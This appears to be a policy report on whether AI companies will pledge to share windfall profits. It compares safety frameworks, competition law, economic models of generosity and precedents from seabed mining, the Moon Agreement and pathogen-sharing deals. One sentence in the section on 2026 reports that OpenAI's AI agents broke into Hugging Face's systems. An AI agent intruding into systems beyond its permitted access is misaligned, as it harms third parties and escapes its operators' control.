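AI companies have copied one another's safety promises much more readily than their pledges to share gains. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy setting out which dangerous abilities in a model would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI published its own policy three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The three policies had a similar structure, which suggests copying, though the British government was also asking companies for safety policies before its summit in November 2023.

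Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four joined later. They had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish a framework of this kind. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 of the 20 that had done so by March 2025. xAI had published only a draft and missed its own deadline for the final version.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise because it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report and did not publish one until weeks later. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

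In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. About two dozen had signed by August. Meta refused, saying the code went further than the law. xAI signed the chapter on safety but not those on transparency and copyright.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Framework by March 2025 | EU code, August 2025 | Sharing pledge, December 2026 |
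|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Google (Alphabet) | Signed | Yes | Signed | No |
| Microsoft | Signed | Yes | Signed | No |
| Amazon | Signed | Yes | Signed | No |
| Meta | Signed | Yes | Refused | No |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Signed | Draft | Safety chapter only | About 1% of shares |
| Mistral | Signed | No | Signed | No |
| Zhipu | Signed | No | Not signed | None known |
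| DeepSeek | Not signed | No | Not signed | None known |

Governments were responsible for much of this change. They invited companies to Seoul, set the deadline and then began to turn the promises into law. In September 2025 California passed a statute that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, whether or not they had promised to. Meta refused to sign the EU code but is still subject to the AI Act. A voluntary promise can therefore bind a company that rejected it, but only after a legislature writes it into law.

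A safety framework also costs far less than a sharing pledge. Writing one takes a team of specialists a few months, while Anthropic's fund took $70 billion in shares. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which lasted from 2019 to 2025, is a better guide to how expensive promises spread. No leading rival is known to have copied it.

### Two tests from 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate on the pace of development, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting the evaluators. Altman agreed with the essay and said OpenAI would match that commitment.

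The word "match" suggests that Anthropic's promise influenced OpenAI. OpenAI copied the specific thing Anthropic had promised and offered only general agreement on the rest. But OpenAI was also under pressure of its own and might have accepted outside evaluators soon anyway. In July its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three days before Amodei's essay OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules.

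Meta is a useful comparison because it faced the same public mood. Three days after the essay, Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down. Two weeks later Meta signed the White House Accord, which encourages companies to use an external auditor. An invitation from the president seems to have persuaded Meta when a rival's example had not, although the accord isn't legally binding and falls short of what Amodei asked for.

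Musk promised shares to American children a day after Anthropic announced its fund. His promise began as a reply to that announcement, which probably influenced its timing.

But the common pressures were also strong. In a Pew survey in June, 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. Nash, who has studied trade associations, points out that an industry adopts codes of conduct when the public doesn't trust it. SpaceX could also use an existing scheme, the Trump Accounts for children. According to the Los Angeles Times, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had pledged more than $320 million of the company's stock to the accounts, and Michael and Susan Dell had promised $6.25 billion.

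Anthropic's announcement probably explains when Musk made his promise, and public anxiety explains why a promise was attractive. The announcement had little effect on the terms, since Musk rejected the idea of a company fund, chose different beneficiaries and offered a much smaller part of the company. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had faced the same anxiety and seen the same announcement, but by December none had made a similar promise.

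### When rivals change the company that promised

Companies that made no promise can also influence one that did. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models' dangers, regardless of what competitors were doing. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, and under the rewritten policy it would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

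OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier, when it revised its framework so that it could relax some requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rivals had copied the idea of a safety framework, but enough of them remained free to continue development that Anthropic saw an unconditional promise to pause as a disadvantage.

A sharing pledge is less exposed to this. A developer that pauses loses time while its rivals keep working, but a developer that shares its windfall pays only after it has won. During the race, the pledge costs it money only if investors value its shares less, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a 5% gift costs little. Still, OpenAI used much the same argument about rivals when it removed the cap on its investors' returns. If one company makes a large pledge, others could therefore decline to match it, and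 the company could then drop it.

### Can companies legally encourage rivals to sign?

A company that wants its rivals to make the same promise has to be careful how it asks them. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis from a project its writer shelved in 2023, considers whether the Windfall Clause could break British competition law.

Competition law bans agreements and "concerted practices" that distort trade. Companies can break it without signing anything together, and even one company's public announcement may count if it makes that company's behaviour more predictable to competitors. In an AI race, a developer that signs the clause tells its rivals that it may have less money for research, and they might feel able to compete less hard. If several developers publicised their signatures and urged others to join, the regulator could treat the arrangement as a concerted practice.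 The clause would then be void, and each company could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

The writer thinks this is unlikely. Companies have ordinary reasons to sign, such as goodwill and recruitment, and it isn't clear that the clause would reduce competition. But the advice is cautious because the penalties are severe. It recommends that signatories and industry bodies avoid promoting the clause to other developers, and that the drafters first ask the regulator for an informal opinion. The advice covers only England and Wales, but Google DeepMind is based there.

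Following it would make a norm harder to build, since campaigners need early signatories to talk about what they have done. An assurance clause could attract more suspicion, because it would tie one competitor's promise to another's. Amodei's proposal that companies coordinate on how fast they develop AI seems riskier still, because they compete on speed.

The winner might also be happy to lose in court, because losing would free it from the Windfall Clause. Suppose its profits equal 5% of world output and its turnover equals 10%. The largest possible fine would be a one-time 1% of world output, while the clause would cost it about 0.8% every year, so the savings would cover the fine in about 15 months. A government that preferred to tax the winner itself might not object to the clause ending.

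Competition law also limits penalties, the remedy that voluntary programmes seem to need most. King and Lenox blame Responsible Care's failure on its lack of penalties, but note that American antitrust rules often restrict how far an industry can punish members that break a collective agreement. Enforcement by independent auditors or a regulator would carry less legal risk.

### Which outsiders can a norm reach?

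Large, well-known American companies are the easiest to persuade. King and Lenox found that bigger and better-known firms were more likely to join Responsible Care. Alphabet is both, and on Metaculus's June forecast its signature would raise coverage from 48% to 81%. Other investors have little power to make Alphabet sign, because Larry Page and Sergey Brin control a majority of its votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta. Persuading those three men may matter more than changing shareholders' opinions generally. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling founder, so investor pressure could have more effect there.

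New companies are harder to influence, even when their founders know the norm well. Former OpenAI leaders started both Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, and neither company seems to have made a sharing pledge. They have few ordinary customers to disappoint and get little public attention. Their staff and early investors could still ask for a pledge while it would require little sacrifice.

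Chinese developers respond mainly to their own government and industry. DeepSeek didn't sign the Seoul commitments, but seven months later it signed similar ones from a Chinese industry body. It might adopt a norm of sharing gains in the same way if the Chinese government wanted one. American public opinion is unlikely to have much effect, and people who download a free model can't put pressure on its developer by refusing to buy it.

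Norms will probably not influence an anonymous group of programmers or a hedge fund that uses advanced AI in secret, because people can't shame a winner they can't identify. Governments care about their reputations, but one that thought advanced AI would decide its security would have a strong reason to ignore criticism. It could also avoid being bound by a new rule of customary international law by objecting while the rule was still forming.

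## Would a winner who promised nothing share anyway?

A company or government that won without a pledge would probably still share something, but the amount could be tiny, and people in other countries might get very little of it. The winner would have more money than its owners could spend on themselves, it might fear its rivals, and some of its leaders would probably think sharing was right. Most of these reasons to share weaken as the winner becomes more powerful.

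### When the winner has more than it can use

Extra money usually matters less to people the more they have. If the winner's satisfaction grows with the natural logarithm of its wealth, going from 1 unit of wealth to 1,000 raises satisfaction by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Giving half away afterwards lowers it by ln 2, or about 0.69, so the winner would keep half the wealth and about 90% of the added satisfaction.

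Giving away half always costs 0.69, whether the winner has 1,000 units or a million, so the logarithm alone gives the winner no reason to share. The winner also has to care a little about other people, and that concern has to fade more slowly than its interest in its own comfort. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers this argument. In a simple version, a winner with wealth $W$ gives away $g$ and values each unit given at $a$:

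$$\ln(W - g) + a\,g$$

The winner does best by keeping its first $1/a$ units and giving away anything beyond that. If $a$ is 0.01, it keeps the first 100 units, so it gives away nothing at a wealth of 50, 90% at 1,000, and 99% at 10,000.

Even a very small share could be enough. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. Whether the state gave 0.1% or nothing would then matter much more than whether it gave 10% or 1%. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

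They also calculate that 5% of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size. A single state giving 0.1% of its output would need an economy about 10,000 times the size of today's US economy to pay for that. Until its economy grew that large, giving 0.1% would do much less good.

The main objection is that some aims can never be fully satisfied. If the winner's satisfaction grows in proportion to its resources, giving up half of them halves its satisfaction. Forethought's examples include someone who wants 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, and someone who collects galaxies. Others might want more monuments than their rival has. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also suggested in *Superintelligence* that returns to wealth might diminish less in future, for example if money could buy a longer life (*Superintelligence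 28*, a reading group's summary of a section of the book).

Suppose the winner in the formula also wants to build monuments, and values each unit spent on them at 0.011, compared with 0.01 for each unit it gives away. It would spend about 91 units on its own comfort and everything else on monuments, so other people would get nothing however rich it became. A small difference in what the winner likes could decide whether it gave away almost everything or nothing.

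The record of very rich people is discouraging. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Richer people don't seem to give away a larger proportion of their money, and few signatories of the Giving Pledge have kept their promise. Billionaires already have far more than they can spend on comfort, so a windfall seems unlikely to change their habits.

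### Buying safety and cooperation

A selfish winner might share because others can still hurt it. A rival government could sabotage its data centres or go to war, and its own government could seize the company. Sharing makes sense for the winner if reducing these dangers is worth more to it than what it gives away.

Suppose a winner has 1,000 units of wealth and faces a 10% chance of a war that would destroy half of it. Its expected loss is 50 units, so it should be willing to give away up to 5% of its wealth to remove the danger. If better defences cut the chance of war to 1%, it should give away at most 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why this motive for sharing weakens as the winner becomes safer.

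*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, suggests offering other countries money, supervised access to advanced models or military protection. In return, they might agree to stop their own dangerous projects or to keep supplying parts for American AI. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's chips, could get both money and protection. These offers are closer to trade than to gifts, so they favour countries that can give something in return.

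A serious rival may want more than money. If the United States asked China to stop developing advanced AI, China might fear that the United States would later break the deal and keep total control of the technology. The essay therefore distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which strengthens the other country. A winner afraid of war may have to offer power, which it has more reason to keep than money.

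A rival also has to believe the offer. A country with overwhelming AI might be able to break its agreements with almost no consequences, and its rivals, knowing this, might refuse a deal that would have helped both sides. But if James Fearon is right that AGI wouldn't protect a country from nuclear retaliation, nuclear powers would remain dangerous to the winner and might keep getting something from it. Countries without nuclear weapons have much less to bargain with.

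A company might also share because it needs customers, and people who have lost their jobs to AI can't buy much. But it would recover only a small part of what it gave them. If it gave away $100, and people spent $20 of that on its products, and half of that $20 was profit, it would get $10 back. A government taxing many companies has a better reason to support consumer spending than any single company does.

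### Acceptance at home

Even a winner that feared no foreign enemy might want its own citizens to accept its power. A government that let a few owners take all the gains could lose an election or face unrest, and a company could lose its licence to operate. This gives a winner reason to share money with the people whose consent it needs.

Winners who share usually do so with people at home. Norway saves its oil income in a fund worth about $2 trillion, which belongs to fewer than six million people. It also gives about 1% of its national income in foreign aid, making it one of the world's most generous donors. China's "common prosperity" donations went mainly to people in China, and Musk's promised SpaceX shares are for American children.

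The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so an American winner could please every voter in the country and still leave out about 96% of humanity.

Public pressure at home could also weaken. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or the wider elite. Rulers have traditionally needed soldiers, police and tax collectors, who could refuse to work. If machines did these jobs, a government could keep more of the country's output for itself. Democracies with working courts and elections are less exposed to this risk, as long as those institutions keep control of the machines.

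### Moral conviction

The winner's leaders might share because they believe everyone deserves part of the gains. Bostrom and colleagues argue that if building advanced AI creates some risk of catastrophe, everyone bears that risk, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. They think fairness then requires that she also get part of the benefits if things go well.

Human rights give the winner another reason to share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of science, but they concede that their argument from human rights loses its force once people's basic needs are met. A winner who accepted only that argument could end hunger, pay for clinics and schools, and keep nearly everything else. The world's poorest people would still be far better off than if they got nothing.

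Bostrom proposed a broader commitment called the common good principle. As *Superintelligence 28* summarises it, people should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, only if everyone stands to benefit and the project follows widely shared ethical ideals. He thought it best to start cooperating early, while nobody knows who will gain the most.

The principle later influenced other proposals. The last of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* is a version of it and specifies that the benefit should go to humanity "rather than one state or organization". Attendees revised and voted on the *AI Principles* at a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, and the institute counts 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people among the signatories. In the institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, the interviewer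 describes the Windfall Clause as an attempt to serve Bostrom's principle.

But the clause is much more specific than the principle, which doesn't specify how much the winner should share, with whom or by when. A company could claim to follow the principle by selling useful products. The signatories also signed as individuals, so the signature of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, doesn't oblige Alphabet to share anything.

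A commenter in the *Superintelligence* reading group doubted that such support would last, arguing that everyone would favour the principle before advanced AI existed, but whoever gained an advantage would be unlikely to share it, especially with competitors or enemies. Forethought makes the related point that many people come to believe they ought to give to charity and still don't. Moral conviction helps only if the leaders hold it, act on it at great expense, and are still in charge when the money arrives.

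### Trading with people who want different things

A winner could also share because others have something it values. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible because people have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animals, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about a lot, and both think the world is better for it.

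One side can also pay the other with ordinary money. A government that won the AI race and cared a lot about wild nature might pay Brazil generously to protect the Amazon. Brazilians who would have preferred to farm the land could end up better off, and the winner would get the protection it wanted.

Forethought thinks the gains from such trades could be enormous. Suppose most people want a pleasant life in our galaxy, while a small group wants to fill distant galaxies with as much happiness as possible. If the majority kept the Milky Way and the small group took the rest, both could get nearly everything they wanted. AI might make such deals easier by finding suitable partners and enforcing contracts that neither side could break.

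All of this requires both sides to have something to offer. A winner that already controlled the land, the machines and the security forces might have nothing left to buy from anyone. The gains also shrink if each side can always use more resources and both need the same ones. For example, a winner that wanted every galaxy for monuments wouldn't give any up.

Trade can also turn into extortion. Forethought describes someone who doesn't care about animals threatening to mistreat them unless an animal lover pays. A powerful winner could threaten everyone else in the same way, and the money would go to the winner. Contracts might prevent this if people signed them before one side became too strong to punish, but such contracts would amount to pledges.

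### What the United States did with the bomb

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This is probably the closest historical case of one country winning a race for a powerful technology, and the United States did offer to share control of the technology.

Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the offer to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or control the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere, from uranium mines to the plants that could make material for bombs. It would also help countries use atomic energy for peaceful purposes. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and get rid of the ones it had.

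The conditions were strict. Other countries would have to accept inspections and give up any weapons projects while the United States still had its bombs. The Security Council's permanent members, including the Soviet Union, would lose their veto over punishments for breaking the rules. President Truman told Baruch that America shouldn't throw away its gun until it was sure others couldn't arm against it.

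The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with countries banning nuclear weapons and destroying the existing ones before working out controls. It was already building its own bomb, and it didn't trust inspectors from an authority in which America and its allies would have a majority. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan had effectively failed. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

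Historians disagree about how seriously Washington expected Moscow to accept its offer. Still, each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. A country that won the AI race would face the same problem, so its offer to share control could fail even if it were sincere.

Congress was less generous than Baruch. In August 1946 it passed a law that stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. It did so despite wartime agreements on cooperation between British and American leaders. A winner's partners could lose out in the same way if the winner's legislature took control of the technology.

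The United States became more willing to share after it lost its nuclear monopoly. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which nuclear powers would contribute uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, though it never became the large fuel bank he had described. The United States also helped dozens of countries with research reactors and training.

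The programme benefited other countries, but it also served American interests. It won friends during the Cold War and made nuclear technology look less frightening while the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Washington shared peaceful nuclear technology but not the weapons. However, the peaceful technology could also help a country build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States.

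### The Marshall Plan and foreign aid

The Marshall Plan is the best example of a rich country sharing on a large scale without having promised to. Between 1948 and 1952, the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion to rebuild after the war. That was about 5% of one year's US output, or 1.1% a year over four years.

Most of the Marshall Plan's money was a gift, and it helped people who had no legal claim to it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* notes that the plan also strengthened America's allies and created markets for American goods. The Soviet Union refused to take part and made its neighbours refuse too. The plan mostly left out much poorer countries in Asia and Africa. Its motives closely match the prudential case for sharing, but the United States had a powerful rival at the time. A winner without a rival would have less reason to do the same.

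In 2024 the main donor countries gave about 0.33% of their national income in foreign aid, less than half the 0.7% target that the United Nations set in 1970. The United States gave about 0.22%. The average share was also about a third of one per cent in 1970, although donor countries have become much richer since then. If wealth alone made countries more generous, that share should have risen.

These rates are still above the 0.1% in Bostrom and colleagues' example, so a winner that merely kept giving at the same rates might do a lot of good. Suppose the American economy grew to 50 times its present size of about $30 trillion, and the rest of the world got the same shares of it as before.

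| Share of US output given abroad | Total a year | Per person outside the US |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as in the example from Bostrom and colleagues | $1.5 trillion | about $190 |
| 0.22%, US foreign aid in 2024 | $3.3 trillion | about $420 |
| 1.1%, the Marshall Plan | $16.5 trillion | about $2,100 |

For someone living on $3 a day, $420 a year would be a rise of almost 40%. American output would be more than $4 million a person. The winner could do more to reduce poverty than any country in history and still keep almost all of its gains.

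### What a gift lacks

People who were promised a share can point to that promise, and in some cases a court can enforce it. If the winner promised nothing, it decides how much to give, who gets it and when to stop. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency, and cancelled most of its programmes. Millions of people abroad had relied on those programmes, but they had no vote in the United States and no contract guaranteeing the money.

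Sharing also depends on who the winner is, because a company is less free to give than its founders may be. A company that had signed a pledge could tell a court that the pledge cost little when it was made, but one that had signed nothing would have to justify the full cost of the gift. An ordinary company might struggle to justify giving away a fifth of an enormous profit. Its owners could still give away their own money. If Alphabet won, a lot would depend on what Larry Page and Sergey Brin chose to do with their shares.

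If a company wins, its government can also tax the gains. A state that wins has no government above it, but it doesn't need to make a profit and can give away as much as its laws and politics allow. But a state's first duty is to its own citizens, and it is more likely than a company to see foreigners as rivals. A company with customers in 150 countries may find it easier to consider people worldwide, at least while it needs those customers.

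The race could also make a generous winner less likely. Developers inclined to share may be more willing to slow down for safety or let a responsible rival go first, and they may then lose to one that isn't. Sharing is probably even less likely if the winner never signed a pledge to share. Suppose five of ten developers would share if they won, and four of those five sign a pledge. Only one of the remaining six would share voluntarily, so if all six are equally likely to win, the chance that an uncommitted winner would share falls from 50% to about 17%.

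That example assumes that developers who want to share usually sign, which may not be true. Some might not sign for legal reasons or because nobody has asked them. Alphabet's silence is weak evidence about what its controlling founders would do with trillions of dollars. As more companies sign, these reasons will become less plausible explanations for not signing.

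## What happened when a powerful country stayed outside other sharing agreements?

A powerful country that stayed outside usually kept its freedom to take the gains and faced few consequences, as happened with seabed minerals and the Moon. But drug companies agreed to share flu vaccines because other countries controlled the virus samples the companies needed.

In all three cases, governments tried to agree on how to share the gains before most of the gains existed, as AI developers are doing now. A treaty can't bind a country that hasn't consented to it, so a lot depended on which countries joined.

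### Seabed minerals

Potato-sized rocks on parts of the Pacific floor contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, argued that minerals beyond any country's waters should belong to all humanity. The General Assembly adopted that principle in 1970 with no votes against, and it became the "common heritage of mankind" in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Convention bars states from claiming this part of the seabed and requires members to share the financial benefits fairly, with particular attention to developing countries.

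The Convention created a publicly owned mining company called the Enterprise and the International Seabed Authority, which would license miners. Each applicant had to propose two sites of similar value, and the Authority would keep one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Miners also had to offer the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms.

The payments worked a little like a Windfall Clause, because the rate rose with profits. Under one option, a miner that had recovered its costs would owe 40% of its mining profits up to a 10% annual return on its investment, 50% of profits between 10% and 20%, and 70% of anything above that. A miner earning a 30% return would owe about 53% of its mining profits. If a company also processed the metal, mining might account for only a quarter of its total profits, so it would owe about 13% of the total, plus a small charge on output.

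President Reagan refused to sign the treaty. He objected to the technology rule, to limits on how much companies could mine, and to the lack of a guaranteed American seat on the Authority's council. Britain and West Germany refused too. Congress had already passed a stopgap law in 1980 that let American companies mine the international seabed until a treaty took effect. In 1984 American regulators issued four exploration licences, and the United States and seven allies agreed not to license overlapping sites.

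By the end of 1993 enough countries had ratified the Convention for it to take effect, but nearly all of them were developing countries without the money to mine. Governments therefore rewrote the terms in a separate agreement in 1994. They dropped the technology rule, the production limits and the fixed profit rates, and decided future rates should be similar to those for mines on land. They also gave a council seat to the country with the largest economy when the Convention took effect, which was the United States.

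Developing countries gave up much of their claim and won over most industrial countries, including Germany, Japan, France and Britain, which had all joined by 1997. President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never voted on it, and the United States, the richest industrial country, still hasn't joined.

The 1980 American act taxed seabed minerals at about 0.75% of their value to help pay for any international sharing scheme the United States later joined. The tax lapsed on 28 June 1990, as Perera notes in *The Ore Without a Common Court* (2026), but the government kept its power to license mines.

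### The first applications to mine

For decades none of this mattered much, because mining the nodules would have cost more than they were worth. In 2022 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, raised about 3,000 tonnes of them in a trial. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits, and within days the company's new American subsidiary applied under the 1980 act. It has since enlarged the area it wants to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, roughly twice the size of Belgium, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026).

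Other companies followed. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, by Alberts and Alegría, counts about a dozen applications from at least seven companies. In the main Pacific zone, the areas that companies hold or have applied for under American law are about half the size of those the Authority has contracted out since 2001.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the American scheme, has never issued a commercial mining permit. It has certified one of The Metals Company's exploration applications, and conservation groups sued over that decision on 30 September 2026 (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). NOAA expected to decide by mid-December on the company's larger application, for commercial mining (Marine Technology News,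 *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Approval would only start an environmental review, but a NOAA official has promised a first mining permit within 12 months (Van Dyke, *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*).

Trump's order also asked officials to assess a new way of sharing seabed benefits, according to the New Zealand news site Scoop. No such scheme is known to exist yet, so a company mining under American law would pay nothing into an international fund.

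### How the Authority's members responded

The Authority's members have been quicker to criticise the American plans than to act against them. In July 2026 they reaffirmed that only the Authority may regulate mining in the international seabed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Many complained that the American applications cover about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Enterprise and developing countries.

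But they left it to their next session to decide whether to ask an international tribunal for a legal opinion. One of the draft questions was whether the ban on claiming the seabed has become customary law, which could bind the United States without its signature. No international tribunal has explicitly ruled that it has, as the International Seabed Authority's *Consideration of a request for an advisory opinion* (2026) acknowledges. NOAA maintains that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, open to any country that shows reasonable regard for others.

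The Metals Company is involved in both systems. Its subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold exploration contracts from the Authority, and the area in the American application partly overlaps their contract areas. The Authority is investigating whether the two subsidiaries broke their contracts. On 18 July the tribunal ordered the Authority to explain its questions to the Nauru company and follow due process, but did not suspend the inquiry, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026).

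Days later, the Authority's council extended the Nauru company's contract. Several members said the extension shouldn't affect the inquiry. Greenpeace had warned that if the company faced no consequences, others would take that as permission to bypass the Authority.

So far, the United States has had less influence and legal certainty because it stayed out of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It can attend meetings of the International Seabed Authority but can't vote. American companies can't get contracts directly from the Authority, although Lockheed Martin held some through a British subsidiary until 2023.

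The bigger problem may come when someone tries to sell the metal. The Convention forbids members to recognise rights to minerals mined outside its rules, so a smelter in a member country could face legal trouble for processing them. Braw (2026) also questions in *Mining without rules* whether foreign insurers and companies would be willing to take part.

Nobody mines the seabed commercially yet, so developing countries have received no mining revenue from either system. Forty-four years after the Convention, the Authority is still working on the rules for mining and for dividing the proceeds.

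### The Moon

The Moon Agreement of 1979 applied the common heritage principle to the Moon's resources. Its members promised to set up a system for sharing those resources fairly once mining was about to become feasible, but put off deciding how large each share would be. The United States and the Soviet Union, the only countries that had landed spacecraft on the Moon, never signed. American space enthusiasts had campaigned against the agreement because they thought it would discourage private investors.

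The Moon Agreement took effect in 1984 with five members. France and India signed it but didn't ratify it. Saudi Arabia joined a rival set of principles, the Artemis Accords, in 2022 and gave notice about six months later that it would leave the Moon Agreement. Its departure left 17 members.

The United States had meanwhile written rules that suited it better. A 2015 law lets American citizens own and sell what they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, which are not legally binding. Signatories accept that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory, which the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids. They promise to share scientific data but not profits.

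About 60 countries had signed the Artemis Accords by the end of 2025, more than three times as many as belong to the Moon Agreement. Some, including Australia and the Netherlands, have joined both.

The United States has lost almost nothing by staying out of the Moon Agreement. Its astronauts had brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil by 1972, but nobody has yet mined the Moon for profit. In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from private companies, in one case for $1, largely to set a precedent that such sales are legal.

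Members never changed the agreement to bring in the leading space powers. A UN working group is drafting principles on space resources, so some form of benefit-sharing could return. But any proposal will have to compete with a rule that most spacefaring countries already accept.

### Flu viruses

Vaccine makers need samples of new flu viruses, and for decades countries sent theirs for free to a network of laboratories run by the World Health Organization (WHO). Companies used the samples to develop vaccines that poorer countries often couldn't afford. Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending samples around the start of 2007, after learning that an Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain.

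Critics said Indonesia's refusal to share flu virus samples endangered everyone, including its own people, because scientists might miss the start of a pandemic. But the refusal gave other governments a reason to negotiate, and in 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

Under the framework, a vaccine maker that wants samples from the network signs a contract with WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list. It can donate at least 10% of the pandemic vaccine it produces, reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay WHO a combined $28 million a year. GlaxoSmithKline and Sanofi are among those that have signed, but no flu pandemic has yet tested whether companies will deliver.

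The contracts bind manufacturers directly, so an American company could sign one even though the United States left WHO in January 2026. A seabed miner's duties, by contrast, depend on which government licenses it.

### Extending the bargain to other diseases

After Covid-19, WHO's members tried to make a similar bargain for other pathogens. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its most contentious part, an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. In an emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO 20% of its output of vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half as a donation, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*. The outlet opposes the agreement, but its summary matches the published terms.

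Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Another round ended on 13 November without a final text, and the target is now May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). Countries can't begin ratifying the agreement until they adopt the annex.

Poorer countries want firm guarantees that if they hand over samples and genetic data, they will receive the resulting products. Richer countries want scientists to have quick and easy access to the samples and data. In July the African countries and the European Union put forward rival designs, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026). Both designs include binding contracts, but they differ on who should hold the data and when a company's duty to share should begin.

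Genetic data makes this bargain harder than the one over flu samples. Chinese scientists published the Covid-19 virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna used it to design a vaccine within days, without a physical sample. A company that can download what it needs has little reason to sign a contract. Some countries therefore want a database open only to users who register and sign a contract with WHO, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026).

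The United States also has other ways to get samples. According to press reports since late 2025, it has asked African governments to share pathogens as part of separate health-aid agreements. If enough of them agree, American manufacturers may not need WHO's network. But outside WHO, the United States has no vote on contract terms that its companies may later have to accept.

### How closely do these cases resemble advanced AI?

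| | Seabed minerals | The Moon | Pathogen samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stayed out | United States | United States, Soviet Union, later China | Indonesia from 2007; United States from 2026 |
| When they had the capability | Trials in the 1970s; first application to mine commercially in 2025 | Landings from 1959 (Soviet) and 1960s (American); no commercial mining yet | Indonesia already had the samples, and American companies could already make vaccines |
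| What it cost them | No vote, and doubts over who will buy the metal | Almost nothing | Indonesia faced criticism and a possible delay in spotting a pandemic; the United States lost its say over terms |
| Did the terms change? | Yes, in 1994, but the United States still didn't join | No | Yes, in 2011, and companies signed contracts |

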